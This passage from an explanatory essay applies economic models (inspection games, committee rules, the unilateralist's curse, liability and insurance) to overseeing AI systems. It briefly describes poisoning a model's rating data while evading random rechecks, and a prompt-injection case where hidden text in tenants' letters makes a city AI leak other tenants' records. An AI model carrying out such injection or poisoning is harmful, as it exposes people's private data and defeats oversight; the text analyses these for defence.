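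She does best to follow Hausken's advice and make all three offices equally attractive to him. That happens when she chooses the first office 61.3% of the time, the second 35.5% and the third 3.2%. He then expects about £19,400 wherever he goes. A second auditor, with a new set of odds, would lower this to £9,700. Extra visits to a single office would achieve nothing, because he would go to one of the others.

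The plan depends on valuing each target correctly. If a forgery at the third office could really bring £40,000, the forger would expect £38,700 there, and equal odds would have protected the fund better. An overseer who is unsure what each target is worth should therefore make the odds more equal than those the formula gives.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a developer that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers could recheck ratings at random, giving more attention to the most influential ones. They cite research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of such ratings noticeably changed a model's output. If the developer rechecks only ratings that look unusual, a saboteur can learn to submit ones that look normal. They also suggest that an auditing organisation could use the same method to divide its reviewers between fields such as coding, medicine and law.

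These are proposals, and the patrols support them only indirectly. Airport security staff know their terminals, whereas an AI auditor may not have thought of the failure that matters most, and so can't assign it even a rough value. Kim and colleagues also point out that human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, which the standard game does not represent well. The method is therefore more promising for known routes with human opponents, such as forged claims or paid raters, than for a general search for faults in a new model.

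## Dividing effort and responsibility in a mixed system

Most AI systems need several kinds of oversight: a skilled search for hidden faults, a way to pool small reports, and a guard on every route. One budget usually covers them all, and whoever divides it will sometimes misjudge whether a task is best-shot, summation or weakest-link.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose three checks have efforts of 0.5, 2 and 3.5, and a funder can buy 2 more units. If effort *x* catches a share 1 − e^(−*x*) of faults, as before, the overall catch rate depends on the rule and on where she puts the money:

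| Rule | Now | 2 units to the weakest | Even split | 2 units to the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 39% | 86% | 69% | 39% |
| Summation | 99.75% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Best-shot | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 99.6% |

Funding the strongest check in a weakest-link task is the worse mistake. The system still misses 61% of faults, when spending the same money on the weakest check would have cut that to 14%. The funder could do slightly better by spending 1.5 units on the weakest check, which brings it level with the middle one, and dividing the last half-unit between the two. The system would then miss 11%. Funding the weakest check in a best-shot task also wastes all the money, but the funder forgoes an improvement of less than 3 percentage points.

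In this example, a funder who can't tell weakest-link from best-shot should therefore help the weak checks unless she is about 95% sure that the task is best-shot. The threshold is high because the strongest check is already so good that improving it gains little. If the three efforts were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, being 60% sure would be enough to justify helping the strongest check instead. An even split achieves part of the gain under every rule, but it catches fewer faults on average than helping the weakest, unless she is nearly certain that the task is best-shot.

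She can also test which rule applies before committing resources. If she sends 20 planted faults through the least guarded route, the system should catch about 8 under weakest-link and 19 or 20 under either of the other rules. This test can't distinguish best-shot from summation, but it guards against the worst mistake.

The choice also depends on how much harm a missed fault does. If the funder has one task of each kind, with the same number of faults in both, and can help only one, the best-shot task deserves the money only if a missed fault there does at least about 18 times as much harm as one in the other task.

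### Who should be able to stop a system

Somebody also has to decide whether a system goes into use, and reviewers can mistakenly approve bad systems or reject good ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued that how an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects which of these mistakes it makes. They wrote about investment projects, but the same arithmetic applies to AI.

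*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) compares three arrangements. In a committee, everyone examines every project, and a fixed number of members must approve it. In a hierarchy, each level examines only what the level below has approved, so a project needs everyone's approval. In a polyarchy, any member can accept a project alone.

Suppose three reviewers each pass 20% of bad systems and 90% of good ones, and they err independently.

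| Approvals needed | Bad systems that pass | Good systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All three (hierarchy) | 0.8% | 73% |
| Two (majority) | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| One (polyarchy) | 49% | 99.9% |

If approval from any one of three reviewers is enough, a single mistaken approval lets a bad system into use. Requiring all three to approve lets any of them stop a bad system, but it also blocks 27% of the good ones.

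The best choice depends on how much harm a bad system does compared with the benefit of a good one. Requiring a third approval blocks another 24.3% of good systems and another 9.6% of bad ones. If good and bad systems are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile when a bad system does more than 2.5 times (24.3 ÷ 9.6) as much harm as a good one does good. If nine systems in ten are good, the threshold rises to about 23 times. A majority rule is therefore reasonable for a program that sorts complaints, while a model that might help someone build a biological weapon probably needs unanimous approval.

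A hierarchy can also save work. It makes the same decisions as a committee that requires unanimity, but it stops as soon as one reviewer objects. With the figures above, the hierarchy needs an average of 1.24 reviews for a bad system and 2.71 for a good one, whereas the committee always needs three. But a later reviewer knows that the earlier ones approved, so may check less carefully.

Adding reviewers without changing the approval rule can make decisions worse. Ten reviewers who each independently pass 90% of good systems would unanimously approve only 35% of them. Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but less than one more for each added member. If reviewers are as likely to reject a good system as to approve a bad one, the committee should require about one more approval for every two members added.

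All of this assumes that reviewers want the same thing, err independently and work equally hard under every rule. The independence assumption matters most for AI reviewers, since they often share errors. If the three reviewers always agreed, 20% of bad systems and 90% of good ones would pass whichever rule the overseer chose.

### When anyone can act alone

The AI industry as a whole resembles a polyarchy. If several developers can each release a similar dangerous model, one developer's decision is enough for such a model to be released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and find that it leads to too much action even if everybody means well.

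In their model, each party estimates the value of some initiative and acts if the estimate is positive. If an initiative is in fact harmful and each party has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* parties goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, *p* is 16%. The chance of a harmful action is then 50% with four parties and 82% with ten. The party that acts tends to be the one that most overestimates the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this, and only one had to be optimistic enough to do it.

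The calculation assumes independent errors, so overlap between the developers' judgements lowers the risk here, whereas it makes a search less effective. If all ten developers always made the same judgement, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 16%. Different opinions help to find faults, but they also make it more likely that somebody will think a bad idea is a good one.

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if any party can block an initiative, the most pessimistic one decides, and too few good initiatives go ahead. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Unanimous review, which rejects 27% of good systems, is a smaller-scale example.

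One remedy is for the parties to share evidence before anyone acts. Another is for each party to set a higher threshold for acting. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is an estimated value of 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. A reviewer with a veto should likewise be slower to use it when many others have one.

It is debatable how often the curse does real damage. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. People who act without permission sometimes expose a scandal or make a discovery that a cautious majority would have stopped. In oversight, an employee who reports a hidden fault against her colleagues' wishes may be the only check that works. A consensus rule should therefore apply to releasing dangerous systems or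 the details of an attack, but leave people free to report faults to a regulator.

An overseer can avoid part of the conflict by separating a pause from a final decision. Suppose any of the three reviewers can pause a release, and a pause triggers a deeper examination that passes only 5% of bad systems and 98% of good ones. Then 5.8% of bad systems and 99.5% of good ones eventually go into use, which is better than the majority rule on both counts. The drawbacks are a delay for 27% of good systems and the cost of the deeper examinations. The arrangement works only if the examination brings new evidence, which a second vote by the same three people would not.

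### Fines and standards of care

Overseers can also change behaviour by deciding who pays when a fault gets through. Varian derives a different answer for summation than for weakest-link.

Under summation, take two parties with stakes *v*₁ and *v*₂, and suppose that party 1 can prevent faults more cheaply, at a cost of *c*₁ per unit. If the fault gets through, party 1 pays a fine equal to the other party's loss, *v*₂. Its payoff is

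*v*₁ × *P*(*F*) − *v*₂ × (1 − *P*(*F*)) − *c*₁*x*₁

A little more effort now brings party 1 the benefit to both parties, because it raises the chance of enjoying *v*₁ and lowers the chance of paying *v*₂. Party 1 therefore stops where the combined benefit of more effort equals *c*₁, which is the social optimum. (Varian's paper prints the fine with a plus sign, which would reward party 1 for failure. His conclusion requires a minus.)

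If the ten cities each have £10,000 at stake and pay £1,000 for a unit of effort, one city would face a £90,000 fine for a miss. It would then do 4.61 units instead of 2.30, which would cut the chance of a miss from 10% to 1%. On average it would pay only £900 in fines. If the cities had different costs, the fine would also move the work to the city with the lowest cost, which voluntary effort does not always do.

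The fine can go to the parties that suffer the loss. Lawyers call this strict liability because the payer owes the money however careful it was. A fully compensated victim is equally well off whether or not the fault gets through, so it stops checking. Under summation this does no harm, since the party that can do the work at the lowest cost should be doing all of it anyway. But Varian warns that overcompensated victims could seek injury, and that many plaintiffs would each claim as much as they could.

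Strict liability fails in the weakest-link case because every party has to make an effort. If one party compensates the other in full, the other does nothing, and the system's effective effort falls to zero however hard the first party tries. Varian therefore turns to negligence. A court sets the standard of due care at the socially optimal effort, *x**, and a party pays the other's losses only if it falls short of that standard.

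Suppose party 2 meets the standard and party 1 is considering whether to do less. Below *x**, party 1's payoff is

*v*₁ × *P*(*x*₁) − *v*₂ × (1 − *P*(*x*₁)) − *c*₁*x*₁

(Varian again prints a plus sign before the penalty.) At *x**, a little more effort by both parties brings a combined benefit equal to their combined cost, *c*₁ + *c*₂. Below *x** the benefit is larger, because early effort helps most. Party 1 pays only *c*₁, so it gains more than *c*₂ from each unit it adds and keeps adding effort until it reaches *x**. Beyond that point, party 2 has the lower effort and further work by party 1 achieves nothing. Other voluntary outcomes remain possible, as Varian notes, but the legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim at.

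In the group of ten cities where one keeps its records on paper, the standard would be 1.97 units. If the city with paper records stayed at 0.69 units while the others complied, it would lose about £43,000 on average, mostly in compensation. Compliance costs it only £1,200 overall, so it will comply, though there is still a case for subsidising it.

Varian adds that negligence rules can also work under summation. A court would then need to know how much each party ought to do, and a single standard for all would make parties with high checking costs do work that others could do for less. Fining the party with the lowest checking costs requires only an estimate of the damage. For a fault in a shared AI model, that party is often the developer, though a city may be better able to notice when its own staff misuse the system.

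A fine is less effective if some failures go undetected. If only one failure in four is detected, the £90,000 fine has to rise to £360,000 to have the same effect. A fine is also less effective if the party can't pay all of it. If the city could lose at most £20,000 beyond its own stake, it would check only until the chance of a miss was 3.3%, more than three times the optimum.

### Insurance and free riding among developers

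Requiring a developer to carry insurance ensures that money is available for victims. It may also give an insurer a reason to demand more care from the developer, although an insured developer has less to lose from an accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) studies when the insurer's influence outweighs the developer's weaker incentive to take care, and applies the answer to frontier AI. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but states that the company did not fund the research.

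Trout concludes that free riding is probably a more important problem for the industry than inability to pay. Customers judge AI developers partly by the reputation of the whole industry, so a developer that cuts corners benefits from its competitors' care. If it causes a disaster, they all suffer. Safety research has a similar problem, because competitors can use the results without sharing the cost.

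The American nuclear industry faced this problem after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when plant owners realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. The industry's mutual insurer accepts only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But it also relied on federal regulators who could revoke a plant's licence, and the owners acted only after an accident. The plants already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before 1979, so insurance alone had not prevented the accident.

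Insurers also free ride on one another. If one pays to make a developer safer, a competitor can offer that developer a lower premium and take the benefit. An insurer that covers the whole industry keeps the benefit of its own research and inspections, and Trout reports that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention. A mutual insurer has the further advantage of giving each developer a vote in the body that polices the others.

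Trout proposes that governments make a few frontier developers insure against specified catastrophes for about $2 billion or more. The law would bar a developer from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since such an insurer would do little to restrain the developer. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer this coverage unprompted, because the risks are new and there are almost no past losses to base a premium on.

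The proposal works best with strict liability. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, and Trout is concerned that a single insurer could keep its payments down by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability seems to conflict with Varian's result for the weakest-link case, but his concern is that compensated victims stop making an effort of their own. A family whose records leak from a city's AI system has no effort to withdraw, so strict liability towards the public can coexist with a standard of care among the organisations that share the system.

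Insurance also becomes harder when many customers depend on the same model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect can cause losses for many customers at once. If the losses of 1,000 insured companies had a correlation of 0.2, the insurer's average loss per company would vary as much as if it insured five independent companies.

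Insurers may not yet judge AI risks well. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. They want insurers to share an incident database and support common research. Much of this would be a public good, so each insurer has a reason to leave it to others.

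### Finding a flaw once and repairing it thirty times

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to Trout and colleagues, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Such a model can turn the search for flaws into a best-shot problem, but each user still has to install the fix.

Suppose thirty cities have an AI system that reads tenants' letters and can look up any tenant in a common register. Hidden text in a letter can make the system reveal other tenants' records. One auditor with full access has a 90% chance of finding this flaw, and the developer can repair it within a day. But attackers can write to any city, so everyone's records are at risk until the last city has installed the repair.

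Twenty-seven cities install updates automatically, and each has a 99.9% chance of finishing before an attacker learns of the flaw. The other three wait for a contractor, and each has a 60% chance. If these delays are independent, the chance that all thirty finish in time is 0.999²⁷ × 0.6³, or 21%. The auditor must also have found the flaw, which lowers the tenants' chance of protection to 19%.

A funder has £60,000. She could buy a second, independent audit as good as the first. She could also pay for technicians in the slow cities, where £20,000 each would raise the chance of timely installation to 99%. Dividing the money equally would give each of the thirty cities £2,000. The usual formula for effort gives these results:

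| Use of the £60,000 | Flaw found | All install in time | Tenants protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Second audit | 99% | 21% | 21% |
| £2,000 for every city | 90% | 37% | 33% |
| £20,000 for each slow city | 90% | 94% | 85% |

A second audit is poor value only because installation is so unreliable. Once the three slow cities have their technicians, it would raise protection from 85% to 93.5%, more than four times the gain it would have brought at the start. The funder should settle how the cities will install repairs before she pays for more searching. If the auditor had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the funder would need to improve both searching and installation.

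Responsibility should follow the same division. The funder names one auditor for the search and secures the auditor's access. The developer, which can repair the flaw most cheaply, pays if it leaves a known flaw unrepaired. Each city has to install the repair within, say, two weeks. A city that had help and still misses the deadline is liable for the losses it causes.

The register's owner should also be able to disconnect a city that is late installing the repair. That city would have to look up tenants by hand for a few days, but disconnecting it would protect everyone else's records without waiting for the last installation. One person can safely have this power because the owner can easily reverse a disconnection. Reconnecting a city should require proof that the repair works, because a mistake at that step would expose all thirty cities again.

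The cities also have to keep the details of the attack secret while they install the repair. If each of thirty informed cities had a 2% chance of deciding that the public should know at once, the chance that at least one would publish early would be 45%. The developer could send the repair first and explain the flaw later, on a fixed date. An attacker might still work out the flaw from the repair, which is another reason to help the slow cities first.

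### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

Repeated audits that find nothing new can all be missing the same faults. Suppose five faults remain, and an auditor has an independent 60% chance of finding each. The chance that she finds none is about 1%, so an empty report is good evidence that few faults she can detect are left, but it is no evidence about faults she can't. A funder who gets two empty reports from similar auditors should pay for a different kind of check, such as a review of complaints, before concluding that the system is sound.

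If each team reports only its own results, the funder can also miss faults that move to another route after a check improves, which is the usual sign of steering. When forged claims fall by 40 on paper and rise by 35 online, the paper team appears to have done very well, but the city has only 5 fewer forgeries overall. If she strengthens the weakest known route and losses don't change anywhere, her list may be missing a route.

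When a junior auditor finds serious faults that the lead auditor missed, the funder should look at what the junior did differently and pay for more of it. Under summation, the funder should watch for total effort that hardly rises after a grant, which probably means others have cut back.

If the list of known faults grows while the harm stays the same, the searchers are doing their job and the money should go to repairing the faults. If reviewers block many systems that later work well elsewhere, either too many people have a veto, or the reviewers are blamed for accidents and get no credit for useful releases.

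None of these signs is reliable when faults are rare. If a city normally has four successful forgeries a year, it has a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in a given year even if nothing has changed. A funder who moves her budget after one good or bad year will often be reacting to luck. She would learn more by planting faults on each route and counting how many get through.
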